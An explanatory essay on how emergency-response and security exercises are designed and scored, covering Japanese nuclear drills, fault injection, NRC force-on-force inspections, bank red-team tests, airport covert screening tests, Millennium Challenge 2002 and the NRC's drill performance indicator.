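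原子力規制庁's *第１５回原子力事業者防災訓練報告会 説明資料* (2023), slides from the NRA's annual review meeting, gives results for individual plants. At Sendai, a water-level gauge in a steam generator failed, so staff had to work out the plant's condition from other readings. A field commander also had to deal with a simulated fire. The regulator called the exercise difficult and gave it an A on all 11 indicators. At Genkai, staff had to recognise from related readings that a radiation monitor inside the containment had failed. That exercise received one B, for notification.

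Many of these grades measure how well a plant keeps the regulator informed. 原子力規制庁's *評価指標に基づく評価結果(一覧)(実用発電用原子炉)*, a table of results, includes separate marks for explaining the plant's condition, the expected course of the accident and the progress of the response. The regulator's players determine the scores for information sharing by filling in questionnaires afterwards on a five-point scale. An A on those indicators means that these players felt well informed, and a plant could earn one even if it lost control of the simulated reactor.

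Japanese nuclear plant operators usually designed their exercise scenarios to reach a General Emergency, which made the endings predictable and narrowed the choice of accidents. In fiscal 2022, the Tomari and Tokai No. 2 plants tried scenarios in which staff stopped the accident earlier, using ordinary plant equipment that had rarely featured in exercises. The change also led the regulator's staff to discover that their reference material on that equipment was inadequate.

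Annual exercise themes can give away some of the surprise. 核物質管理センター's *防災訓練実施結果の原子力規制委員会への報告について* (2025) describes an October 2024 exercise at a safeguards centre in Rokkasho that assumed simultaneous accidents at several sites in the same area. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority had already set this assumption for that year's exercises, so anyone who had read the policy would have expected accidents at neighbouring sites, even without knowing how they would start.

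### An obstacle for one player

An impediment is an obstacle to the planned response, such as a blocked road or a dead phone line. What it tests depends largely on who learns about it and when. FEMA's evaluation criteria for nuclear exercises include whether officials identify and resolve impediments to evacuation. A controller might tell one police officer about a crash on the main road. If she doesn't report it, the county will keep directing cars toward it. The obstacle has to last long enough for officials to reroute traffic and tell the public about the new route.

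CDC's *Nuclear Power Plant Incident Scenario*, a template from the US public health agency, gives players the obstacles at the start. A tornado has made evacuation routes impassable and cut power to half the community, including its shelters. Planners fill in the names of the blocked roads. The exercise tests whether people can plan around a known obstacle, but nobody has to discover it or tell others about it.

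Removing a tool can reveal that several parts of a plan depend on the same thing. During one BSEE exercise, a simulated power cut left a company unable to operate the blowout preventer, the valves that seal a well on the seabed, because the underwater robot on board also lost power. A plan could easily list the robot as a backup without anyone noticing that it relied on the same supply. BSEE recommended a separate power supply for such robots.

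Removing a person works the same way, as in Lochbaum's proposal to take out one or two of the main responders. This tests whether the deputies can cope, but the person who sits out misses practice they may not get again for two years. The obstacle also has to affect a task that evaluators score. Declaring an official "missing" when they have no decisions left to make makes the exercise look harder without making it harder.

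Nobody seems to have a full count of how often nuclear exercises include such obstacles. In correspondence published by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, the NRC defended its statement that most plants already included natural disasters in their drills. It could not provide documentation because none existed for many drills, so it relied on what experienced inspectors had seen. The statement may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the disasters blocked any roads or were only mentioned at the start of the scenario.

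### Letting a controller choose

A controller who chooses obstacles during play can respond to what the team is doing. If a team relies heavily on one pump, the controller can make that pump fail. With a fixed events list, the same pump would fail for every team, including teams that did not need it.

Japanese inspectors tried a limited form of this at Shikoku Electric's Ikata plant in fiscal 2022. The company's exercise staff and the regulator agreed a list of malfunctions beforehand. During the exercise, an inspector chose malfunctions from the list, gave them to a field commander and checked the commander's decisions. The NRA's secretariat thought the method useful for training commanders to improvise. However, the trial did not involve the emergency centre or actual field work. The secretariat planned more trials and aimed to start regular use in fiscal 2024.

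The agreed list prevents an inspector from inventing something impossible, and it gives the company time to work out what each malfunction would do to the plant's data. But some of the company's staff then know every possible obstacle and have to keep the list from the players.

### Real faults in running systems

Software companies can go further and cause real failures, a method engineers call fault injection. Google has run company-wide Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) since 2006. Some of the tests interrupt actual systems, while others make staff unavailable, for example by pretending that an earthquake has cut off the California headquarters. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live service during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

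Using a real fault removes much of the controllers' work, because the system produces consistent readings that they would otherwise have to invent. It also prevents players from using a clever solution that would work only on paper. The fault can also reveal connections between systems that no planner knew about and that a scenario writer therefore could not have included.

Injecting faults into a live system may cut off service to real customers. Companies can accept that risk when they have spare servers and can undo the fault within minutes. A chemical plant can't split a chlorine hose for a drill, so it has to use simulators, dummy equipment and messages from the drill's controllers. Fault injection therefore gives strong evidence about small, reversible failures but much less about disasters, which are too dangerous to cause deliberately.

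### Surprise against comparable scores

When controllers choose obstacles freely, scores are hard to compare. If one shift at a chlorine plant gets a flat radio battery and another gets a missing incident commander, a difference in their scores may only reflect what the controllers picked. A plant that improved could also score lower than the year before because its inspector had become more inventive in choosing obstacles. A live opponent who looks for weak points would make scores even harder to compare.

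One remedy is to sort a list of obstacles by difficulty and draw the same number at random from each level. Suppose a list has nine obstacles, and a competent team's chances of overcoming them are:

| Level | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Easy | 95, 90 and 85 per cent |
| Medium | 70, 65 and 60 per cent |
| Hard | 45, 40 and 35 per cent |

Each exercise uses three obstacles. If the controller chooses them freely, the team can expect to overcome an average of 2.7 when all three are easy but only 1.2 when all three are hard. If the controller draws one from each difficulty level, the average ranges only from 1.8 to 2.1. This makes scores much more comparable, and players still can't predict which obstacles they will meet.

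Even with this draw, the score depends partly on luck. If the team faced the middle obstacle from each level, it would overcome all three about 23 per cent of the time and at most one about 26 per cent of the time. A fall from three obstacles overcome to one between two exercises would therefore be weak evidence that the team had got worse.

The difficulty ratings also require data. If the 27 or so graded nuclear exercises in a year each used three of the nine obstacles, each obstacle would come up about nine times. For an obstacle with a true success rate of 65 per cent, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points after one year and 9 after three. By then players would probably have learned much of the list, so planners would have to keep adding new obstacles and test them in practice drills before relying on their ratings.

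None of the regimes described here combines all the parts of this remedy. The inspector at Ikata chose from a list, and the secretariat's account doesn't mention random draws or difficulty levels for the entries. Japan's 50 per cent standard applies to an operator's targets, not to individual obstacles. Chaos Monkey chooses servers at random but doesn't sort them by how hard their loss would be to handle.

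Planners could divide the exercise into two parts. The first would contain the same timed tasks every year, such as classifying the emergency and notifying the county, with no added obstacles. In the second, controllers would introduce surprises and report the results separately. Regulators would compare plants on the first part and use the second to look for weaknesses. The first part would gradually become predictable, so a good score on it would show only that staff could do the basic tasks when they expected them.

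### Safety limits and stop rules

Surprises can hurt people who don't know an exercise is under way, or who mistake a real danger for part of it. Controllers should usually simulate a blocked road by telling the driver it is blocked, because a lorry parked across the road might stop a real ambulance. A manager who is "missing" for the exercise should stay reachable in case of a real emergency. The NRC's 2012 checklist required scenario packages to cover the safety of both the plant and the players.

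Safety also limits which conditions an exercise can cover. In 2019 BSEE sensibly postponed the deployment part of one full-scale exercise because of the weather. But oil also spills in storms, and crews tested only in fair weather would seem more capable than they are. The U.S. Coast Guard encourages units to spread their exercises across the year so that companies show they can respond in every season.

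A stop rule should state who can end the exercise, what phrase they use and how everyone returns the system to normal. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a test at Google that showed why the last part matters. Engineers blocked access to one of a hundred databases to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers stopped the test at once, but their method for undoing the change failed, and they needed about an hour to restore full access by other means. Google then required engineers to test the undo procedure before any test on that scale.

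Scoring rules can discourage people from stopping an unsafe exercise. In the Japanese trial scheme, one indicator gets its lowest grade when an exercise does not go as planned, for example because a controller intervenes and interrupts it. A controller who sees a responder with a loose breathing mask should not have to weigh the plant's grade before stopping the exercise. The scheme would be safer if it left safety stops out of the grade.

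## Drills against a live opponent

Mock attackers study the site and attack where the defence looks weakest, so they can find a gap that neither the planners nor the defenders knew about. A controller who picks obstacles from a list can only use those that somebody thought to include. Mock attackers also react to what the defenders do. If the guards all run to one side of a building, the attackers can try the other, whereas a scripted fire stays where the planners put it.

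### How to measure a guarded site

The textbook measure comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on protecting nuclear material. Mary Lynn Garcia sets it out in *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001):

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means enough guards reach the attackers before they finish their task. It depends on how early an alarm detects the attackers, how long the barriers then delay them and how fast the guards arrive. Neutralisation means the guards, once there, stop the attack. If the probability of interruption is 0.9 and that of neutralisation is 0.8, the effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the attackers would succeed about 28 times in 100.

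Each route into a site has its own pair of probabilities. Suppose that an invented site has three:

| Route | Interruption | Neutralisation | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

If a scenario writer picked routes at random, the guards would win 66 per cent of the time. An opponent who knew the site would always take route C, and the guards would win 45 per cent of the time. Extra guards on route A would not change that figure, and a scripted exercise along route A could run every year without anyone noticing the weakness on route C. Real attackers might not find route C, so 45 per cent is a pessimistic estimate, but the owner has no good reason to assume they won't find it.

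Evaluators can't estimate either probability well from a few exercises. Each exercise ends in a single win or loss, so unless evaluators record when the alarm sounded and when the guards arrived, a loss doesn't show whether the guards were late or arrived in time and were beaten. Evaluators can only observe neutralisation in exercises where the guards arrived in time. The sample is also too small to rule out luck, since a site with an effectiveness of 0.72 would win two exercises in a row about half the time.

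Interruption is easier to study separately than neutralisation because its tests are easier to run. An operator can test its sensors and time its guards hundreds of times on ordinary days, although these tests reveal little about how the sensors would perform against somebody trying to avoid them.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Since 1991, the NRC has tested plant guards through force-on-force inspections, in which a mock adversary force attacks the plant and the guards try to stop it. Until 2001, each site had an inspection about once every eight years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. A 2005 law required exercises at least every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

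The attackers must stay within the design-basis threat, the NRC's description of the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. It covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, and the details are secret. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, the NRC considered the version it issued that April to be the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to face under existing law. The limit therefore reflects what the government can ask of private guards. Terrorists could exceed it, and winning the exercises doesn't show whether a plant could defeat such an attack.

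In 2025 an inspection took two weeks on site. In the first week, inspectors toured the plant, read its protective strategy and used a mock-up of the site to talk through attacks. With advisers from the US Special Operations Command, they designed attacks on the weaknesses they had found. The mock attackers had two weeks to plan and rehearse before the second week on site, when the exercises took place. During the exercises, the plant's normal guards stayed on duty while a second team fought the mock battle. Both sides fired blanks from weapons fitted with lasers, and sensors registered the hits.

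To win, the attackers must reach and "destroy" a complete target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the spent fuel pool. Plants have backup systems, so destroying one pump is usually not enough.

The attackers are independent of the plant's guards but not of the nuclear industry. The NRC told its commissioners in 2026 that the industry's lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, manages one of the two adversary teams and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and the military advisers supervise both teams and would have to notice if an attacker was not trying very hard, which is difficult for an observer to judge.

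### What counts as a loss

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 2025, the latest year with published results. Inspectors visited 17 power plants and one fuel facility. They planned two exercises at each and completed 33 of the 36.

| Outcome | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved strategy and protected the target set | 30 |
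| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of a target set, but the guards saved the rest | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards' strategy failed to protect the target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so badly that inspectors could not judge it | 0 |
| Cancelled | Bad weather stopped two exercises and a lapse in federal funding stopped one | 3 |

The guards' success rate was therefore 91 per cent. Using that figure in Garcia's formula as the chance of stopping a real attack would be a mistake, because the inspectors looked for weak points, which lowers the rate, and the guards knew which week to expect an attack, which raises it. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect that would allow a correction.

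An exercise can be indeterminate because the guards won in a way their plan did not foresee. This makes sense if the NRC wants to know whether the plan works, since a lucky improvisation may not happen again. But guards who improvise well would be very useful in a real attack. Japan's regulator, by contrast, gives an emergency exercise scenario the top grade for realism only if it calls for improvisation.

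Between 2018 and 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. All eight led to "Green" findings, the lowest of four grades, which means very low security significance. That is a surprisingly mild grade for an exercise in which the attackers could have caused a meltdown, since a minor fault in the paperwork can receive the same one.

The law requires the NRC to report the results to Congress every year, and the NRC sent the 2025 report in June 2026. The public version gives only totals, so people who live near a plant can't learn from it whether the plant's guards lost. The NRC withholds the details of each inspection, which are in a separate enclosure, because a list of plants with weak defences would help an attacker.

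The agency has also been reluctant to treat the exercises as tests. The NRC's older *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes them as "not pass/fail inspections". But the annual count of ineffective exercises has given outsiders something very close to a failure rate.

### Extra guards and other distortions

The exercises of the 1990s show how much preparation can affect a result. GAO reviewed reports on all 80 evaluations that the NRC held between 1991 and September 2001, each of which could include several mock attacks. Plants had up to 12 months' notice, and in at least 45 evaluations the plant had used extra guard training or stronger defences to prepare. Attackers won at least one mock attack in 10 of those 45 evaluations (22 per cent), and in 19 of the other 35, where plants kept to their security plans (54 per cent).

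The plants chose whether to prepare, so some of the gap may come from other differences between them. The groups are also less distinct than they look, because many plants in the "normal" group had probably strengthened their defences too. The written reports mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the security plan required, by an average of 80 per cent. If extra guards help, the 54 per cent figure understates how often attackers would have beaten the everyday guard force.

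Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026) that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's total of 29 failures in 80 evaluations, which would leave only two failures in the last 23. The two counts seem more likely to use different definitions of failure than to reflect a sudden improvement by the guards. Either way, plants failed far more often then than they do now. Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10 per cent of plants a year. The eight ineffective exercises since 2018 suggest the lower end of that range, if the NRC inspected about 18 sites a year.

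The opponent in the early exercises was weak as well. Off-duty guards and plant managers played the attackers, usually with rubber weapons, and controllers had to guess who had hit whom. The NRC never used the full design-basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that the attackers would then have won too often, and that this might have ended the programme. The organisers thus kept the opponent weak partly to protect the programme, so the results could not show whether a plant would withstand the design-basis threat, as the law required.

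The redesigned programme of 2004 brought in trained attackers and laser equipment but kept the advance notice. Some notice is unavoidable, because a plant has to find a second team of guards, and real guards with loaded weapons must know that the attackers are actors. NRC officials had argued that an exercise without notice could end with someone being shot, CBS News reported in 2003. The risk of a shooting is a reason to warn the plant, but not to let it hire extra guards for the week of the exercise. The US Department of Energy, which guards its own nuclear sites, dealt with this by letting a site strengthen its defences before an exercise only if it kept the improvements afterwards.

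Secrecy about the attack plan is also imperfect. NRC (2013) described the plan as a closely guarded secret known only to the mock attackers and the inspection team. The agency told its commissioners in 2026 that the plant also receives the plan, because plant staff have to prepare the controllers, and that the plant can object to parts it considers unrealistic. These staff are not supposed to tell the guards. However, GAO's follow-up report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) says that a lapse in protecting the scenario may have helped the defenders in one exercise that GAO's investigators watched.

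Other distortions help the attackers, and some can work in either direction:

| Feature of the exercise | How it helps the defenders | How it helps the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Guards are rested, alert and freshly trained | Little or no help |
| Safety rules | Attackers can't use real force or take dangerous routes | Guards can't drive, climb or shoot as they would in earnest |
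| Inside knowledge | Plant staff who know the plan may leak it | Attackers receive a plan based on tours and the plant's own documents |
| Time limits | Attackers can't wait weeks for a careless moment | The exercise may end before outside police could arrive |
| Simulated danger | Guards face no risk of death, so none will freeze or flee | Attackers face none either, and can take risks that real ones might avoid |

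Evaluators can't simply add up these effects, because the importance of each depends on the exercise. The outcome of a short fight near a fence may depend almost entirely on how controllers handle the simulated weapons, while advance notice matters more when the exercise depends on whether guards notice something unusual. Evaluators can at least record which distortions affected the outcome. A report that the guards won after a controller's pause gave them time to regroup is much more useful than a rating of "effective".

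### Banks that do not know they are under attack

Banks can test their defenses without the advance notice that nuclear plants need to keep guards from shooting the mock attackers. The European Central Bank published a framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Specialists first study which criminals or states might attack a particular bank and how they tend to work. A red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, which is kept secret from the staff who defend the network.

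The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that the authorities select to run tests of this kind, normally at least every three years. The detailed rules require the red team's active phase to last at least 12 weeks. Such a test is much closer to the real task than a mock attack on a nuclear plant, because a bank's defenders have to notice something wrong during normal work, amid thousands of harmless alerts. The plant's guards know which week the attack will come, so they only have to stay alert for a few days.

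If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it what the rules call a leg-up, such as access that a patient attacker might eventually have gained. Without this help, the red team could spend the whole test on one strong outer defence, and the bank would learn nothing about the defences behind it. A leg-up resembles the contingency message in a scripted exercise and needs to be recorded just as carefully, because reaching the payment system means something different if the bank gave the red team its initial access.

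After the test, the red team and the defenders review the attack step by step. The authority then confirms that the bank ran the test according to the rules, but does not certify that the bank is secure. Outsiders don't learn the results, so customers know that a test took place but not whether anyone detected the intruders. They get even less information than a nuclear plant's neighbours, who at least see national totals.

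DORA also sets rules on how independent the opponent must be. The largest banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff under certain conditions, but they must use outside testers for every third test, and the specialists who study the threat must always come from outside.

### Covert tests at airports

Airport screening suits covert tests because the task is short and the same people repeat it all day. An inspector carries a forbidden test object through the checkpoint, and the screeners either find it or miss it. A government can run thousands of these tests a year, so the results should give a far better estimate of the failure rate than two mock battles at a power plant would.

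Few official results are public. GAO reported in 2000 that US screeners had missed 13 per cent of the dangerous objects in tests in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987. Later rates were secret, but GAO disclosed that screeners performed considerably worse when the tests more closely resembled how a terrorist might behave. The 13 per cent miss rate therefore applies only to screeners facing that year's test objects. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security ran more covert tests in 2017. The public summary reported weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures, but gave no rates.

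The trade magazine POWER ran the headline "Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents". It reported that nuclear guards had failed in only one of 23 exercises in 2014. The comparison is weak even if both sets of figures are right. The guards, unlike the screeners, knew that an attack was coming, and spotting a hidden object in a queue of travellers has little in common with fighting off an armed team. A covert test measures one person's attention on a normal day, but testing how the airport would respond after the alarm would take an exercise involving the police and the airlines.

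### When the opponent wins too early

The US military's Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best-known case of organisers restraining an opponent. It ran for about three weeks that summer, cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, some in the field and others in computer simulations. The Joint Forces Command organised it to try out new ideas for fighting a war quickly with better information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the opposing force.

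Near the start, Van Riper struck first, in a way the US side did not expect. The simulation counted 16 American ships as sunk, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the ships and continued, but then restricted his force, for example by telling him not to use certain weapons while American troops landed. Van Riper gave up command before the exercise ended in a US victory, and complained that the organisers had scripted the result.

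The command's leaders denied rigging the event. They described it as an experiment with many parts, and said the opponent had been free to act in only some of them. Thousands of real troops, ships and aircraft were available for a fixed period, and they had landings to rehearse. If the simulated war had ended in its first days, most of the troops would have gone home without rehearsing them.

This is a good defence of the restart. Nuclear planners similarly prevent an early repair so that the county can practise an evacuation, and restarting didn't erase what the defeat in the first days had shown. But it doesn't justify claiming that the final victory supported the new ideas. The command later acknowledged in its own report that the constraints had grown until "the end state was scripted". From then on, the exercise could still test whether units could carry out a landing, but not whether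 an enemy could have stopped them.

The organisers could have avoided much of the dispute by treating the event as two exercises. The first would have ended when the ships sank and been recorded as a loss. The second would have started with a new fleet and a published list of what the opponent could not do. Any exercise with a live opponent can use this method, and the only drawback is some embarrassment.

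### New limits on the nuclear attackers

The NRC is changing who designs its mock attacks and how strong they may be. Michael King, the agency's senior manager, put the staff's proposals to the commissioners in February in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). He argued that simulations and pauses can distort an exercise, and that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. He proposed dropping the labels and no longer treating a loss as a violation in itself. Plants could also write the detailed scenario after the NRC had chosen the targets, the direction of the attack and the attackers' capabilities.

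King also told the commissioners that the staff planned to cap the difficulty of scenarios, using a scoring method that the industry was developing. The Department of Energy has a similar system. A cap would make exercises at different plants easier to compare, and the staff expect it to make them more realistic by focusing them on the most probable kinds of attack. The staff would also stop acting out some tactics that they find hard to simulate fairly, and use other inspections to check for weaknesses against those tactics. King acknowledged that people might think the exercises no longer test the whole design-basis threat. They would be right about any tactic that the exercises leave out.

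*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision in April to approve the new treatment of results and the larger role for plants. King had wanted two exercises in each inspection, because a single one may end quickly or test only one narrow route. The commissioners kept it at one, alongside a separate NRC inspection of an exercise the plant runs itself. At a site with an effectiveness of 0.72, the guards would win a single exercise nearly three times in four. After the current 2026–2028 cycle, the commissioners want the NRC to stop running mock attacks and observe one exercise run by the plant.

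The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the package as the product of 25 years' experience. It says the security inspections will keep their basic goals at about half the previous cost, and the NRC will still review and approve the scenarios. Mock attacks are expensive. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* notes that a plant must staff two complete guard forces without excessive overtime. Lyman objects that exercises run by the plants would offer too many ways to help the guards win, and he calls the legal basis for the change dubious.

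Lyman's worry about independence is well founded. In the background note for its commissioners, the NRC listed an independent adversary force, standard laser equipment and NRC-written scenarios as three safeguards against conflicts of interest, and said that none of them applies when it observes a plant's own exercise. It also reported that mock attacks still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not readily find in security plans. A plant might find those weaknesses itself if it hired a capable opponent and let that opponent choose the route, but its managers would be paying for a result they would rather not see.

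King's proposals would make mock attacks more like the NRC's emergency exercises, for which plants already write the scenarios. But letting a plant write the scenario weakens a mock attack more than an emergency exercise, because attackers, unlike accidents such as a burst pipe, look for the weakest part of the plant. Plant staff who write the attack can steer it away from a weakness or fail to think of that weakness.

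The commissioners told the staff to adjust their oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly. A decline will be harder to detect once the annual report no longer counts ineffective exercises and each plant chooses its own opponent. The staff have until June 2028 to explain how the transition will work.

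## How performance is scored

Most emergency exercises, unlike mock attacks, have no winner, so evaluators have to decide which of the players' actions to measure and what standard they must meet. They can record whether the players did a task, how much they achieved, or how fast they were.

In a drill at a chlorine works, the emergency centre has to get a school's pupils indoors. An evaluator could record that the centre made the call, that 380 of 400 pupils were inside afterwards, or that the call came four minutes after the report of gas. Each measure has a weakness. Recording only whether the call was made gives a clear instruction and a muddled one the same score. The number of pupils indoors is closest to what parents care about, but in many exercises nobody actually moves, so the evaluator would have to rely on an estimate. The response time is precise only if everyone agrees whether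 the clock starts when the alarm sounds, when the supervisor notices it or when the supervisor understands what it means.

### The NRC's drill indicator

The NRC's main measure, the Drill/Exercise Performance indicator, combines the first and third kinds. It covers three actions by plant staff: classifying the emergency, notifying state and local authorities, and recommending how to protect the public. Every occasion on which one of these actions is due is an opportunity, and it counts as a success only if the action was both accurate and on time:

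indicator = successes ÷ all opportunities in the previous eight quarters × 100

The detailed rules are in NEI 99-02, a guideline the NRC produces jointly with the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). Revision 8 has applied to data since January 2025, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*. Each action has a 15-minute limit, but the time starts at a different moment for each.

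| Action | The clock starts when |
|---|---|
| Classification | Instruments show that the plant has reached a preset condition for declaring an emergency |
| Recommendation | Staff have the data they need to make one |
| Notification | Staff have declared the emergency or settled on a recommendation |

The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) quotes a regulation that requires plants to be able to notify the authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The limit for notification matches this requirement.

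A full-scale drill typically contains eight opportunities: three classifications, one recommendation and a notification for each of those four. A plant that counted eight such drills in two years would have 64 opportunities. If its staff succeeded in 60 of them, the indicator would be 60 ÷ 64 = 93.75 per cent, which is in the Green band.

| Band | Score | Failures out of 64 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
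| Green | 90 per cent or more | 0 to 6 | The operator corrects its own problems, under routine inspection |
| White | 70 to just under 90 per cent | 7 to 19 | The NRC oversees the corrections more closely |
| Yellow | Under 70 per cent | 20 or more | The NRC has to get involved in the corrections |

Drill scores have no Red band, the band that marks an unacceptable loss of safety margin for some other indicators. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that no risk calculation links a given drill score to a plant having to shut down, and that inspectors are better placed to judge very bad performance. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that several White results no longer add up to move a plant into the next level of oversight.

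A single percentage can hide a serious weakness. If all four failures in the example were late recommendations, then half of the eight recommendations the plant made in two years were late, and the plant would still be Green. The notifications could all have been on time, because they are timed from when the recommendation is ready.

The NRC first planned three separate indicators. It combined them because it expected a plant to make only about five recommendations a year. With ten in two years, one failure would lower a separate indicator to 90 per cent and a second would lower it to 80. The NRC also argued that the three actions depend on the same training, procedures and equipment. Both points are reasonable, but operators could publish the three counts beside the total without attaching any penalty to them.

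The 90 per cent threshold has a weak statistical basis. NRC staff took inspection reports on graded exercises from 1994 to 1997, assumed ten opportunities in each exercise, and counted each opportunity as a success unless the inspectors had reported a problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96 per cent. They then took the square root of that percentage, about 9.7, and treated it as the standard deviation. Subtracting it once from the success rate gave about 87, which they rounded up to 90, and subtracting it three times gave 67, which they rounded up to 70.

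The NRC acknowledges that this may not be "mathematically rigorous". The square root of a percentage does not measure how much scores vary. For n independent opportunities, each with probability p of success, the standard deviation of the success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.96 and n = 64, this is about 2.4 percentage points, so a typical plant would rarely fall below about 91 per cent by chance. The Green threshold is therefore close to sensible, largely by accident. The Yellow threshold is more than ten standard deviations below the average, so only a plant with a severe and lasting problem would reach it. Failures tend to cluster in one bad drill, so real scores vary more than the formula suggests, but not nearly enough to change that conclusion.

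When failures cluster in one drill, the result also depends on how many drills a plant runs. If a team fails all eight opportunities in one drill and none in the others, a plant with 64 opportunities scores 87.5 per cent and turns White, while a plant with 120 scores 93.3 per cent and stays Green. The first plant could reach 90 per cent by adding two perfect drills, which would give it 72 successes out of 80.

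The NRC considered limiting how many opportunities a plant could count but decided against it. No regulation requires a plant to hold more drills when its performance declines, but the indicator gives it a reason to. This is good for training but makes the score less useful for comparing plants. The NRC estimated that a plant with one reactor would have about 60 opportunities a year, although the assumptions it lists give only 52, and a plant can schedule many more.

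Operators must count graded exercises and real emergencies, and may also count other drills that they formally assess. They can't remove a scored opportunity because it went badly. In 2016, the NRC also told inspectors to check that exercise scenarios clearly identified these opportunities beforehand. Operators can still decide in advance not to count a difficult practice drill.

The NRC saw from the start that one well-rehearsed team could take part in every scored drill and keep the plant Green while everyone else went without practice. Plants therefore also report a second indicator, the share of their key emergency staff who have recently taken part in a drill. Green requires 80 per cent, which some inspectors thought too low to mean much. Taking part shows only that someone has practised, but a plant with a single good team would find it much harder to satisfy both indicators.

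### What counts as a success

Small changes in the counting rules can change a plant's score, so the industry and the NRC argue over them. NEI (2024) counted more than 50 questions about the guideline's indicators that had been settled since 2013. Two of the disputes over the drill indicator involve more than bookkeeping.

The first concerned the form a plant uses to notify the authorities. Revision 7 of the guideline listed ten entries, such as the class of emergency, the wind, whether a release was under way and whether the event was a drill. If one entry was wrong, the whole opportunity counted as a failure. If staff get each entry right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, they will complete all ten correctly only about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904).

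NEI (2018) proposed scoring only the entries that authorities need to decide how to protect the public. The class of emergency, the recommendation and the time of the declaration would always count. The date, the wind, the description of the event, its code number and the reactor unit would count only if the local authority needed them. The plant would have to agree with the authority on which ones it needed and keep a record. Staff would still have to report and correct errors in entries that didn't count.

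The proposal would make the score reflect consequences better, since a wrong date is unlikely to delay an evacuation. But it would make plants harder to compare, because a mistake that failed an opportunity at one site might not count at another. NEI replied that forms already differed between sites. Wind is the most doubtful choice for an optional entry, because an official can question a form that recommends evacuating one side of the plant when it shows the wind blowing towards a town on the other. The old rule already forgave small errors in wind speed and direction that would not have led to a wrong recommendation.

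The NRC's *Archived FAQs* lists a 2019 item labelled "EP DEP Whitepaper" among the changes that went into Revision 8, so some version of the proposal probably became the rule.

The second dispute was about whether to count emergency declarations that an operator later withdrew. In NEI's *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency Following a Retraction* (2019), the industry proposed leaving them out, arguing that if there had been no emergency, there had been no valid opportunity, so neither a success nor a failure should count.

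NRC staff disagreed. They called real declarations "a true test" of whether a plant can classify and notify quickly and accurately, and wanted evaluators to judge plant staff by the information they had at the time. The industry accepted this, and NEI's *Counting DEP Opportunities from an Emergency Following Retraction* (2021) gives the agreed wording, under which anything learned after the event does not affect the score.

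The staff's position is better. The people at Watts Bar who had to decide whether to declare an emergency didn't yet know that their fire was only a smoking transformer. If operators in such a case took 40 minutes to decide, they would have been just as slow in a real fire, and the industry's proposal would have removed the evidence of that slowness.

However, the rule makes little difference to the scores. The seven emergencies declared at power plants in 2020 produced about 14 opportunities, counting one classification and one notification for each. Drills and exercises would produce about 3,240 a year, assuming 60 at each of 54 sites. Real emergencies therefore make up less than 0.5% of the opportunities the indicator measures.

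### Grading the operator's own critique

The indicator leaves out much of the response, including equipment repairs, worker protection and accident analysis. The NRC relies heavily on the operator's formal critique of its own staff's performance in these areas.

The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) defines a weakness as performance in a drill that would have prevented staff from carrying out the emergency plan effectively in a real accident. The NRC does not treat a weakness as a performance deficiency if the operator identifies it in its critique. If the operator misses it, the NRC treats that failure as a performance deficiency and grades how serious it is.

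If a repair team enters a room without checking the radiation level during an exercise, the plant's operator can avoid a finding by recording and correcting the mistake, but may receive one if it praises the team's speed instead. This gives operators a strong reason to report mistakes honestly, and it helps inspectors, who can't watch everyone. The NRC budgets 80 to 85 hours for inspecting a graded exercise.

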